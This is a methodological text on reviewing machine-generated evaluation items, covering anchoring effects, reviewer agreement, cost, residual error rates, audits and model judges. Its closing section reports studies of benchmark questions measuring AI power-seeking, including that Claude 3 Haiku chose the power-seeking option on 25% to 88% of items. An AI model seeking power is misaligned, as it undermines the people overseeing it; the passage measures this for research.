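The table compares Tang and colleagues' display with the strictest blind version, in which the reviewer sees one sub-question and all ten paragraphs:

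| Fault | Original question and answers shown, with two gold paragraphs | Blind answering, with ten paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Broken grammar | Visible | Visible |
| Wrong bridge entity, such as "Mother Love Bone" for Andrew Wood | Visible if the reviewer checks the text | Visible as a mismatch |
| Wrong key from HotpotQA, such as "Buffalo" for a river | Visible if the reviewer checks the text | Visible as a mismatch |
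| A second valid answer in a gold paragraph | Easy to miss | Visible if the reviewer lists every answer |
| A second valid answer in a distractor | Invisible | Visible if the reviewer lists every answer |
| A lost condition | Visible, but the reviewer may fill it in from the original question | Often visible, as several valid answers |
| A sound question that isn't a step of the original | Visible | Invisible |
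| A missing step | Visible | Invisible |

Neither display is enough by itself. A blind reviewer can't tell that a good question is unrelated to the original one. Blind answers can also differ from the key when the item isn't faulty, because reviewers misread texts and word their answers differently.

### How strongly a suggested answer sways people

The case for blind answering depends on how much a displayed answer influences the reviewer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, people labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, using 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

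One group worked unaided. Three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form. They were free to ignore the suggestions.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
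| GPT-4's average F1, measured against the people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The people who saw suggestions didn't save any time, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Telling them the suggestions came from AI made little difference, since the overlap was between 81% and 87% in all three groups. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the result either. The forms included test questions with clear answers, and the aided groups failed these about as often as the unaided group.

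Giving reviewers suggestions can change what a dataset appears to show. People working unaided found the motive "Basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while the group with plain-text suggestions found it in 19. The aided groups also felt more confident about their work, so a confident reviewer may still have accepted a bad suggestion.

These labels were a matter of interpretation, and unaided annotators often disagreed about them. *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studies how people and a language model can share annotation work when labels are either right or wrong, which is closer to reviewing answer keys. Megagon, the research lab behind the study, reports that more help from the model made people more accurate when the model was right, but that wrong labels made them less accurate. Seeing the model's explanation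 as well made no difference when the label was wrong.

This can make the average result misleading. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 keys are right and 100 are wrong, and a reviewer judges 85% of both kinds correctly without help. When the answers are shown, the same reviewer judges 95% of the right keys correctly but only 60% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy rises from 85% to 91.5%, so showing the answers looks like an improvement. But the number of wrong keys that get through, which the review is meant to catch, rises from 15 to 40.

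For factual questions that reviewers can check against the text, the pull of the displayed answer should be weakest where the text flatly contradicts it. A reviewer who looks up the river in the Mwabvi reserve is unlikely to accept "Buffalo". The pull should be much stronger where both the displayed answer and another one are plausible, as with the two film actresses. Whether an item "needs" two hops is also a matter of judgement, and reviewers already know how the dataset classifies it, since it comes from a collection of multi-hop questions. None of these experiments tested reviewers of multi-hop items, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

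### Judging first, seeing the answer second

Annotators can use a model's answer without letting it influence their first judgement. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) built a set of short texts in eleven languages for Duolingo, the language-learning company. The labels record what a sentence reveals about its speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. Because of results like those of Schroeder and colleagues, the annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own decisions.

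One trained annotator labelled all the texts in each language. A senior expert then checked random items and selected items on which the annotator and the model disagreed. If a case remained doubtful, the annotator's label stood. Without this rule, the expert's check could have let the model influence the labels, which the first step had prevented.

Gao and colleagues didn't test whether this order reduces the influence of the model's labels, and with one annotator per language they couldn't measure agreement. They found that annotators mostly erred by overlooking attributes. Compared with the revised labels, at least 90% of the attributes originally marked were correct for eight of the nine labels, but annotators had often found only about half of those present. For instance, they missed that an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker. The sample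 included extra cases of disagreement, so ordinary texts would show fewer omissions. A second opinion can fix such omissions because it is easier to recognise an overlooked answer than to find it.

The same approach for a sub-question set would have four steps:

1. The reviewer sees the first sub-question and all ten paragraphs, and writes down every answer that the text supports.
2. The reviewer does the same for the second sub-question.
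3. The stored answers appear, and the reviewer explains each mismatch.
4. The original question appears. The reviewer decides whether the sub-questions are its steps and whether a condition has gone missing.

The order of the first two steps matters because the second sub-question contains the answer to the first. A reviewer who has read "What year did Guns N Roses perform a promo for End of Days?" already knows the answer to the question about the movie. The fourth step has to come last because a reviewer who has seen the original question can fill in lost conditions without noticing. These steps take more reading than Tang and colleagues' protocol, so a builder might apply them only to a sample.

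### One reviewer or several

A second reviewer catches some of the faults that the first one overlooks, but not faults that are impossible to see in the material displayed. Suppose 20 of 100 faulty items have a hidden fault of this kind, and each reviewer independently finds 70% of the other 80. One reviewer misses 44 faulty items, two together miss about 27, and three together miss about 22. The third reviewer finds only about five more faults, while a better display might expose the 20 hidden ones.

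The builder also has to decide how to combine the verdicts. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30% of the visible faults and wrongly objects to 10% of the sound items:

| Rule | Visible faults missed | Sound items stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if at least two object | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Reject if anyone objects | 2.7% | 27.1% |

Geva and colleagues counted an item as valid if two of three workers approved it, which amounts to the first rule. The second rule catches far more faults but would discard over a quarter of the good items. It works better if an objection sends the item to a further check instead of rejecting it.

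Even careful reviewers disagree fairly often. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had three people judge whether a program had kept the meaning of mathematical statements when translating them into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each pair of reviewers agreed on between 75.9% and 91.1% of cases. One dispute was about a property that the translation never states but that follows automatically from the type of object it uses. Two reviewers rejected the translation and one accepted it. The instructions didn't cover this situation, so more care would not have settled the dispute.

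A percentage of agreement can also flatter the reviewers. If two people each accept 90% of the items at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If those two reviewers agree on 90% of the items, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.44. When most candidate items are fine, kappa is typically modest even if agreement is high. The number of faults that both reviewers found is often more informative.

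High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right either. Thomas and colleagues give the example of annotators who record "student engagement" by counting raised hands. They will agree almost perfectly and all overlook the quiet students who are paying attention. Three reviewers who all read the original question first will likewise agree that a sub-question with a missing condition is clear. If they also all saw the same suggested answer, they may agree only because of the suggestion. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

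Thomas and colleagues also criticise the common practice of discussing disagreements until agreement is high enough and then reporting only the final figure. The first, independent verdicts are the valuable ones for a test builder because they show which questions people can read in two ways.

### Experts or crowdworkers

Crowdworkers can check HotpotQA answers without much specialist knowledge, because the answers are in the paragraphs. A sub-question that has lost a condition, or whose answer is only one of several, still reads well. Recognising these faults takes more training, so a good reviewer for these items is someone who has seen many bad splits.

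A trial is a practical way to find such people. Thomas and colleagues cite a method for observing students in class that requires trainees to reach a kappa of 0.6 with a certified trainer before they collect data. A builder could similarly test candidate reviewers on 20 or 30 items with known faults, including a few with two valid answers.

Schroeder and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence and that experts might better resist a bad suggestion, but they tested only crowdworkers. Experts cost more, so it makes sense to give them the cases where others disagree. Thomas and colleagues describe a project in which two experts independently reviewed the difficult cases on which models had disagreed, then agreed on an answer. The resulting labels were more reliable than the originals.

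A model could replace one of several reviewers. To check whether it can, Thomas and colleagues recommend a statistical test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples. It measures whether the model agrees with the rest of the group at least as well as an individual person does. The result holds only for the kind of item tested, and a model that misses the same things as the people will pass easily.

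### A disagreement isn't always an error

When a reviewer's answer differs from the key, someone has to find out why. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own abilities, includes such a check of labels produced by programs and models. One author labelled 420 items from six experiments without seeing the automatic labels, then examined the disagreements in a separate pass.

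| Cause of the disagreement | Items |
|---|---|
| The program had misread a model's reply | 40 |
| The item was ambiguous | 1 |
| The automatic label was wrong | 1 |

The list has 42 entries, but the agreement rates imply 43 disagreements, so one appears to be missing. The two labels differed for about 10% of the items, but Wang counts labelling errors in only 0.24%. Treating every disagreement as a wrong label would have overestimated the error rate by a factor of about forty.

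The other 40 still matter, however, because a program that misreads a reply may record the wrong score even though the key is right. Fixing them requires better answer extraction rather than better keys. The 0.24% figure also needs some care, because more than half of the audited items came from one experiment, in which Wang found no wrong labels. The one wrong label was among 50 items from another experiment. That is 2% of that sample, and the true rate there could be anything from near zero to about 11%.

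Five people also labelled 600 items without seeing the automatic labels. All five agreed on only 85.5% of them, even though the task was fairly clear-cut.

A reviewer's answer to a sub-question may differ from the key for four main reasons. The key may be wrong, in which case the reviewer should correct it or drop the item. Both answers may be valid, in which case the question should be more precise. The two may be the same answer in different words, like "Salma Hayek" and "Salma Hayek Pinault", so the builder should store both. Finally, the reviewer may have made a mistake. Only the first two are faults in the item, so readers can't judge the quality of the keys if a report gives only the total number of disagreements.

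### Errors that pass review

Reviewers also agree with wrong answer keys, and these errors don't appear in any count of disagreements. To find them, someone has to check the items again in a different way. The best recent evidence comes from mathematics, where experts translate theorems into Lean. This resembles converting a dataset, because a program can check that the result is well formed but not that it has kept the original meaning.

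*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that were translated by hand and then reviewed by the translators. Two language models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then searched for mistakes, and the translators checked what the models found. For 11 of the 50 papers, the translation contained a mistake that the translators' own review had missed. For another 7, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A sub-question set can contain both kinds of error, since a bad split is like a faulty translation and a wrong HotpotQA answer key is like an error in the published paper.

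Since the dataset's release, nobody has found another mistranslation, and automatic systems have proved 40 of the 50 statements. A proof shows that a statement isn't false by accident, but a mistranslated statement can still be true. Larger collections also contain mistranslations. FormalConjectures, which contains 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of mistranslations by October 2026.

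People who mark finished proofs miss errors too. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined cases in which a model rejected a proof that the dataset's annotators had labelled correct. When the model was GPT-5 mini or stronger, most of these rejections pointed to a real and critical error, so a strong model's objection is a good reason to recheck the proof. Many smaller models rejected sound proofs, so checking a weak model's objections would mostly waste the reviewer's time.

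Mechanical checks can find errors that a comparison of two texts misses. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, insert numbers into a formal statement and calculate whether it holds. They tried this on 351 statements from a larger release of Zhang and colleagues' collection. The check flagged 41 that a language model, GPT-5.2, had labelled "correct", and expert review found a real defect in every one. This is therefore mainly evidence about models as reviewers, but a person could easily overlook most of these defects too, because the fault was in the source.

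According to one statement, approximating a function by the first terms of its power series leaves an error of at most a constant C times a power of |z|. The Lean translation is faithful, and every model that judged it approved it. But the statement is false. For eᶻ and the first two terms, it requires |z| ≤ C|z|² for all small z, so C would have to be at least 1/|z|, and no constant satisfies this as z approaches zero. A reviewer who only compares the translation with the original will miss the error, just as a reviewer who only compares a sub-question with the HotpotQA question can't discover that "Buffalo" isn't a river.

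Mei and Douglas' other mechanical check looks for theorems whose assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. It replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it doesn't depend on the original conclusion. In one case, the translator had ordered a sequence of numbers by their real parts instead of their absolute values. This made the assumptions contradictory, and only this check caught the error.

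Strict checks produce false alarms, and better generators make the problem worse. Experts reviewed the statements labelled "correct" that Mei and Douglas' checks had flagged, and across all the checks they found 61 defects and 35 false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54, but other models later reviewed those 54 and found a translation error in only 4. If a builder screens a newer model's output with an older model, reviewers will spend most of their time on items that are fine.

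There are no numerical tests for questions about films and football teams, but a program can run several simple checks on every sub-question item:

- The answer to a sub-question already appears in it. This catches "Mother Love Bone" and questions that the splitter assigned to the wrong type.
- The answer doesn't appear in either gold paragraph. For any answer other than yes or no, this suggests a wrong key or at least a different spelling.
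- The second sub-question doesn't contain the first answer. Either the program never filled the blank, or the question is an intersection question with two independent parts.
- Both gold paragraphs contain the final answer, as with 1999 in the *End of Days* item. The answer may be right, but a model could find it in the wrong place.

These flags are best kept hidden until the reviewer has made a first judgement, because a flag can influence that judgement and an item without one may look safer than it is. None of these checks would flag the question about Ethel Houbiers, so the reviewer still has to read the whole paragraph.

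## How much checking is enough: cost and residual error

A builder can always add another reviewer or round of checks, and so has to decide when the set is good enough. That decision depends on the cost per finished item and the residual error rate, which is the share of finished items that are still faulty.

### Hours per item

Two researchers spent about 20 hours reviewing roughly 450 WebDetective questions and kept 200 (44%), according to *Demystifying Deep Search*. That is about 2.7 minutes per question reviewed and 6 minutes per question kept. For *Omanic*, ten students spent about 300 hours on 1,172 candidate questions and kept 967 (83%), or about 15 minutes per question reviewed and 19 minutes per question kept.

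The tasks were very different. A WebDetective reviewer read one short question, usually with two or three sentences of evidence, and judged whether the evidence was necessary and sufficient and whether the wording contained hints. An Omanic reviewer looked up four sub-questions and their answers in Wikipedia, wrote out the calculations, checked that the steps fitted together and corrected any mistakes. The Omanic guidelines also list three scores for sub-questions and five for the whole question, or 17 per item if reviewers scored each sub-question separately.

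Omanic's reviewers spent nearly six times as long on each candidate question as WebDetective's did. They spent only about three times as long per question kept, because WebDetective's reviewers rejected more than half of what they read.

WebDetective's figure of 20 hours for human review may be too low. Both researchers supposedly reviewed the questions independently, at two to three minutes each, but one person would need 15 to 22 hours to review all 450 questions once. Either most questions had only one reviewer, or the 20 hours are per person, which works out to 12 minutes for each question kept.

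Reviewing takes longest when people have to find evidence themselves. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) adds a fixed collection of documents to a set of hard web-research questions. Its 14 student annotators had to mark the passage that supported each clue and search for at least 20 minutes before giving up on a question. By contrast, the crowdworkers who checked BPB's altered questions for Geva and colleagues took a median of 31 seconds per item, or about a minute and a half in total for the three workers who checked each one.

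| Set | Reviewed | Kept | Hours | Minutes per item reviewed | Minutes per item kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPB, items from HotpotQA | 1,325 | 1,179 (89%) | about 34 (estimated from the median) | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| WebDetective | about 450 | 200 (44%) | about 20 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| Omanic | 1,172 | 967 (83%) | about 300 | 15.4 | 18.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 1,005 | 830 (83%) | over 400 | 23.9 | 28.9 |

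At BPB's rate, 1,000 finished items would take about 29 hours. They would take about 100 hours at WebDetective's rate, 310 at Omanic's and 480 at BrowseComp-Plus's. Tang and colleagues' annotators read two paragraphs and checked three answers per item, a task closer to WebDetective's than to Omanic's.

Acceptance rates are comparable only if candidates are counted from the same stage. The reviewers for *SkillGenBench* (2026), a set of tasks for AI agents, kept 187 of the 678 candidates they inspected (27.6%). *KLEAR* (2026), a set of Korean questions, kept 287 of 1,964 candidates (14.6%), but automatic checks removed most of them before human review. The published figures imply that only about 300 reached human reviewers, who accepted roughly 250 on first review. Another 35 passed after a model rewrote them using the reviewers' comments.

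Model calls tend to cost less than human work. *FinInteract* (2026), a set of ambiguous questions about company filings, cost $0.31 in model fees per accepted item. About half of that went to attempts on passages that didn't support a suitable question. The figure excludes the cost of human spot checks on 10–20% of the items. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, the 6 minutes of human work for WebDetective would cost $1.50, and the 19 minutes for Omanic about $4.65.

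Model fees can still exceed reviewers' pay when models do most of the checking. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) spent about $3,200 on model calls and about $2,500 on paid reviewers. People reviewed only the cases that the automatic stages left unresolved, which took 455 hours. Volunteers did some of that work, so the $2,500 understates the cost of using only paid reviewers.

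### How many faulty items get through

Three quantities determine the residual error rate. Let p be the share of candidate items that are valid, a the probability that a reviewer accepts a valid item, and m the probability that a reviewer accepts a faulty one. Of all candidates, the reviewer accepts a share pa that is valid and a share (1 − p)m that is faulty. The residual error rate is therefore:

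(1 − p)m / ((1 − p)m + pa)

Suppose a reviewer has a = 0.95 and m = 0.10. Both values are assumptions, since none of the sets in the table comes with a measurement of either.

For BPB's items from HotpotQA, p is 0.89, so out of 1,000 candidates, 890 are valid and 110 are faulty. The reviewer accepts about 846 of the valid ones and 11 of the faulty ones, so about 1.3% of the accepted items are faulty.

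For WebDetective, the acceptance rate is known but p isn't. The acceptance rate equals pa + (1 − p)m, which gives:

p = (acceptance rate − m) / (a − m) = (0.444 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) ≈ 0.41

On these assumptions, about 182 of the 450 candidates are valid and 268 are faulty. The same reviewer accepts 173 of the valid candidates and 27 of the faulty ones, so about 13% of the finished set is faulty, ten times the share in the first case.

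These figures are illustrations, not estimates for the two sets. BPB's 89% comes from reviewers' judgments. If those reviewers had erred at the assumed rates, p would be 0.93 and the residual error rate 0.8%. WebDetective's reviewers also applied stricter criteria and may have missed far fewer than one fault in ten. The acceptance rate gives only an upper limit on m, which can't be above 0.44 as long as reviewers accept valid items more readily than faulty ones.

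Reviewing multiplies the ratio of faulty to valid items by m/a, regardless of p. Before review, WebDetective has about 1.5 faulty candidates for every valid one, compared with 0.12 for BPB. Cutting WebDetective's residual error from 13% to 1.3% through review alone would require the reviewer to miss fewer than one fault in a hundred (m = 0.008). A better generator could achieve the same reduction by raising p from 0.41 to 0.89.

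A stricter reviewer also rejects more good items. If m falls to 0.05 but a falls to 0.80, WebDetective's residual error rate drops only to about 8%, and the set shrinks from 200 questions to 159.

*Query-Guided Analysis and Mitigation of Data Verification Errors* (Schreiber and Amsterdamer, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A source is right 10% of the time, and a checker labels 20% of its statements wrongly. The checker rightly labels 8% of all statements "correct" and wrongly labels another 18% "correct", so more than two-thirds of the statements with that label are false.

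Choosing a stronger model can be enough to improve the generator. In *TS-Skill* (2026), a set of questions about data series, automatic checks sent 41.6% of the items to people when the small model Qwen3-8B generated them, and 14.3% when GPT-5.4 did. The checking model apparently changed too, so a more lenient checker could explain part of the drop. However, human raters who didn't know which model had written each item also rated GPT-5.4's items highest.

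A stronger generator's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, which would raise m. If m rose from 0.10 to 0.40 while p rose from 0.41 to 0.89, the residual error rate would be about 5%, still well below 13%.

### Measuring the reviewer

To measure m, a builder can damage some sound items and mix them into the reviewer's queue. For sub-questions, this could mean replacing the bridge entity with the title of the other paragraph, deleting a condition or changing an answer key. The share of damaged items that the reviewer accepts is an estimate of m. Undamaged items that an expert has already approved give an estimate of a. The builder has to remove the damaged items afterwards.

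A few dozen planted faults are enough to identify a careless reviewer but not to estimate m precisely. If the reviewer misses 5 of 50, the estimate is 0.10, but the true value could be from about 0.03 to 0.22. With WebDetective's p, the residual error rate could be from 5% to 25%.

The assumed value of 0.10 for m may be optimistic. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal planted nine major errors in each of three papers and invited 607 peer reviewers to assess them. The reviewers found 2.6 errors on average, so they missed about 70%. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages between 2.58 and 3.0, with 418 to 522 reviewers for each paper. A clinical trial report is much harder to check than a sub-question, but if m were 0.7 for sub-questions too, about 8% of the items in the set would be faulty even with BPB's good candidates.

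Testing a check with planted faults doesn't show how many good items it rejects. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested an automatic checker for database questions by planting failures in correct answers. They also ran the checker on a model's ordinary answers, where it withheld 35.7% of the correct ones.

Builders can also plant only the faults they have thought of. Venkat and Anjali give the example of a program that counts the sites in one state that hold a certain chemical. The query runs without an error but returns 2 instead of 213, because staff had stopped filling in the location column years earlier. Someone who didn't know the column was incomplete would never think to plant that mistake.

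Double review can uncover unexpected faults. Two people check the same items separately, and the overlap between their lists indicates how many faults both missed. Biologists use this method to count animals. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who estimated the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord in 1896. If the first reviewer finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂ and both find b of them, the simplest estimate of the total is:

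N = n₁n₂ / b

Suppose the reviewers find 40 and 35 faults, with 28 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 35 / 28 = 50. Together they found 47 different faults, so about three remain. The first reviewer found 28 of the second's 35 (80%), so m = 0.20. The second found 28 of the first's 40 (70%), so m = 0.30. With small numbers, researchers often use Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(b + 1) − 1, which also gives about 50 here.

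This works only if the two reviewers find faults independently. Usually they both find the easy ones, so their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low. If the set also contained 20 faults that the display hid from both reviewers, the estimate would still be 50, although the true total would be 70. Webster and Kemp calculate that the common formulas often underestimate the total even without this problem.

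False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains this with animal counts based on genetic samples, where an error in reading a sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. If the first reviewer also objected to 10 sound items, n₁ would be 50 and the estimated total would be 62.5. Someone therefore has to decide which objections are justified before doing the calculation.

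*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the method needs the number of faults found by only the first reviewer, by only the second, and by both, so the builder must keep each reviewer's verdicts separate. For sets where many workers each see only a part, *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) suggests a related method from ecology, which estimates the number of undiscovered faults from how often additional checks find new ones.

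Rechecking rejected items shows how many good ones the reviewers wrongly excluded. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a survey of research papers, reports such a check. After an initial screening and a partial second one, 591 papers remained excluded. A new reader checked 122 of them, with at least two from each of 41 categories of exclusion, and found seven that belonged in the survey. The weighted estimate of the share wrongly excluded was 4.5%, with a range of 0.7% to 8.4%.

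That 4.5% is a share of the rejected papers, so it is not the same as 1 − a, the share of valid items that reviewers reject. The survey ended up with 1,522 papers, and its estimate implies that about 21 eligible papers were still missing, so a is about 1,522/1,543, or 98.6%. In the WebDetective example, a = 0.95 means that about nine of the 250 rejected questions were valid.

### Auditing the finished set

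To audit the finished set, someone draws items at random and checks them more thoroughly than the original reviewers did. This gives an estimate of the residual error rate without assumptions about p, a or m.

An evaluation set can still contain faulty items when an audit finds none. If 3% of the items in a large set were faulty, a random sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of containing no faulty items. So if an auditor finds no faults in 100 items, the residual error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For any sample without faults, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size. To rule out an error rate above 1%, an auditor would need to check 300 items and find no faults.

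The limit is lower if the sample is a large part of the set. For a finished set of 200 questions, like WebDetective, finding no faults in a sample of 100 would put the limit at four faulty questions, or 2%.

If the auditor finds three faults in 100 items, the best estimate is 3%, but the true rate could be from 0.6% to 8.5%. With 15 faults in 500, the range narrows to 1.7% to 4.9%. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole set if it is smaller. Only 18% of the human-annotated datasets it surveyed reported an error rate. Those rates had a mean of 8.27% and a median of 6%, so the 1.3% in the BPB example would be unusually low.

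Auditors miss faults too. If an auditor finds only 80% of them, finding none in 100 items is consistent with an error rate of up to 3.75% instead of 3%. An auditor who uses the same display as the first reviewers will also miss any faults that the display doesn't show.

*MMBench-Live* (2026) is a set of questions about images that a program renews in an hour or two for about $30. Its builders checked a random 10% of the images for each task, repeated this with two further samples, and found 96.06% of the answers correct. They checked only the final answers, not the solution steps. A similar audit of a sub-question set could miss an error in the first sub-question or its answer.

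A random sample can include some question types at a higher rate than others. A builder might sample intersection questions at a higher rate, because the title rules often fail on them, and then weight each type's fault rate by its share of the full set. Suppose a set has 800 bridging and 200 intersection questions, and an auditor checks 100 of each, finding two faults in the bridging questions and 15 in the intersection questions. The estimated fault rate for the whole set is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 17 faults in 200 items, or 8.5%.

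*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested such groupings on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice exam questions, with the answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points when the labels were spread across groups in proportion to their size, and 4.56 when each group got the same number. Plain random sampling would give about 2.8 points by the standard formula, so proportional sampling saves some labels, but taking equal numbers from each group is worse than not grouping.

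### When a model should read the items first

A model can check thousands of items cheaply, which could reduce the number that people have to read, depending on the model's own a and m. Choi and colleagues call these the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and correct its acceptance rate with the same equation that gave p for WebDetective.

People first have to label some items to measure a and m. That is only worthwhile if it takes fewer labels than auditing the set directly. For equal precision, the ratio of labels for a direct audit to labels for measuring the judge is:

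p(1 − p)(a − m)² / (p√(a(1 − a)) + (1 − p)√(m(1 − m)))²

A ratio above 1 means the judge saves labels. With p = 0.89, a = 0.95 and m = 0.10, it is about 1.4. If the judge accepts 40% of faulty items instead of 10%, the ratio falls to about 0.5, and people label about twice as many items as they would without the judge. The formula assumes unlimited judge calls. It also assumes that the builder already knows which items to use for measuring a and m, so the real savings are smaller.

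Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings in which one model judged another's answers to the exam questions, and only six saved labels. None did on a second set, which had questions about images. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a pairing would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but its ratio was only 0.25. GPT-5.5 was right about the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, 89% of the time, and its ratio was 1.45. If most answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate even though it barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

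Judge calls also cost money, so in each of the six pairings the judge is cheaper only if a human label costs more than a break-even price. The six break-even prices are about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. At $15 an hour, one 31-second check by a BPB worker costs $0.13, so the judge would save money in only the first pairing. A 15-minute Omanic review costs $3.84, so the judge would save money in the first four. The break-even prices come from exam questions and are only a rough guide for sub-questions, but models are clearly more useful where human checks are slow.

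A corrected error rate doesn't identify which items to remove, so the model has to flag individual items, and it misses many faulty ones. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared several automatic signals with expert labels for 373 exam questions, nine of which were faulty. Each signal detected two to four of the nine. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found no single method that detected every invalid question.

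In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) got much better results by flagging items with unusual patterns in the answers of 114 models. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Checking only the flagged items can still miss many faults. At these rates, if the method flagged 50 items in a set of 1,000, about 40 of them would be faulty, but so would about 28 of the 950 unflagged items.

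The builder also has to decide what to do with a flag. Suppose a model flags 80% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones, and people review with a = 0.95 and m = 0.10 as before. For 1,000 candidates the results are:

| Share of valid candidates | Arrangement | Items people read | Items kept | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | People read everything | 1,000 | 857 | 1.3% |
| 0.89 | People read only flagged items | 177 | 916 | 3.4% |
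| 0.89 | Program drops flagged items; people read the rest | 823 | 763 | 0.3% |
| 0.41 | People read everything | 1,000 | 444 | 13% |
| 0.41 | People read only flagged items | 517 | 570 | 29% |
| 0.41 | Program drops flagged items; people read the rest | 484 | 358 | 3.3% |

Reading only the flagged items makes sense when the generator is good and a few percent of faulty items are acceptable. It removes more than four-fifths of the work. It is a bad choice with a weak generator because so many faulty items go unflagged. In that case, it is better to drop the flagged items and have people read the rest. This halves the reading and cuts the error rate by three-quarters, but also discards some good items.

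The table assumes that people and the model miss different faults. If they tend to miss the same ones, such as a second valid answer, the last arrangement will leave more faulty items than the table shows.

If the model gives a score instead of a yes or no, the builder can combine the two arrangements. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, set two thresholds. Their program accepts answers that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to an expensive, reliable checker. It also sends the checker a small random sample of the answers it accepted or rejected. Without this sample, a threshold that is too lenient would keep letting errors through unnoticed. In the table's second row, 22 of the 823 unflagged items are faulty, so checking 100 of them at random should turn up two or three faulty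 items.

When reviewers can't read every doubtful item, the most doubtful ones aren't necessarily the best place to start. Schreiber and Amsterdamer give the example of a database that lists one person as the founder of ten companies. If one entry is almost certainly right, the person is almost certainly a founder, and checking the other nine won't change that. Similarly, the sub-question failure rate is calculated only from questions that the tested model gets right, so reviewers with a few hours left could start with the ones that strong models usually get right.

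## Bias carried over from the generator, the filters and the source

An evaluation set can favour one model even if every item in it is sound. Suppose 700 of 1,000 correct questions are about sport because the generator tends to write about sport. A model that knows a lot about sport will score higher than it would on a balanced set. A reviewer who reads the items one by one will approve all 1,000 and miss the bias, which shows up only when someone compares the whole set with another one.

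*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares two reading tests, DROP and CondaQA (which tests reasoning about negation), with new versions written by language models. The new questions were often valid by the original annotation guidelines and cost far less to produce, but they were easier for language models than the originals.

### The model-written evaluations of 2022

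An early example is the large collection of model-written evaluations that Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. One part has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as inclination to seek power. The answer key marks the option that shows the behaviour. People wrote about a third of the questions and language models wrote the rest, with crowdworkers spot-checking the results.

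*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024) compares how models answer human-written and model-written questions. The share of answers showing the tested behaviour differed between the two by 14 percentage points on average for GPT-3.5 and by 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. The shares should be similar if both kinds of question measure the same behaviour. In the worst case, Haiku chose the power-seeking option in 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

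The questions also differed in topic and formality. A simple linear rule applied to numerical representations of their meaning separated the two kinds with 99% success. The researchers themselves struggled to tell them apart when reading single questions at random, as a reviewer does.

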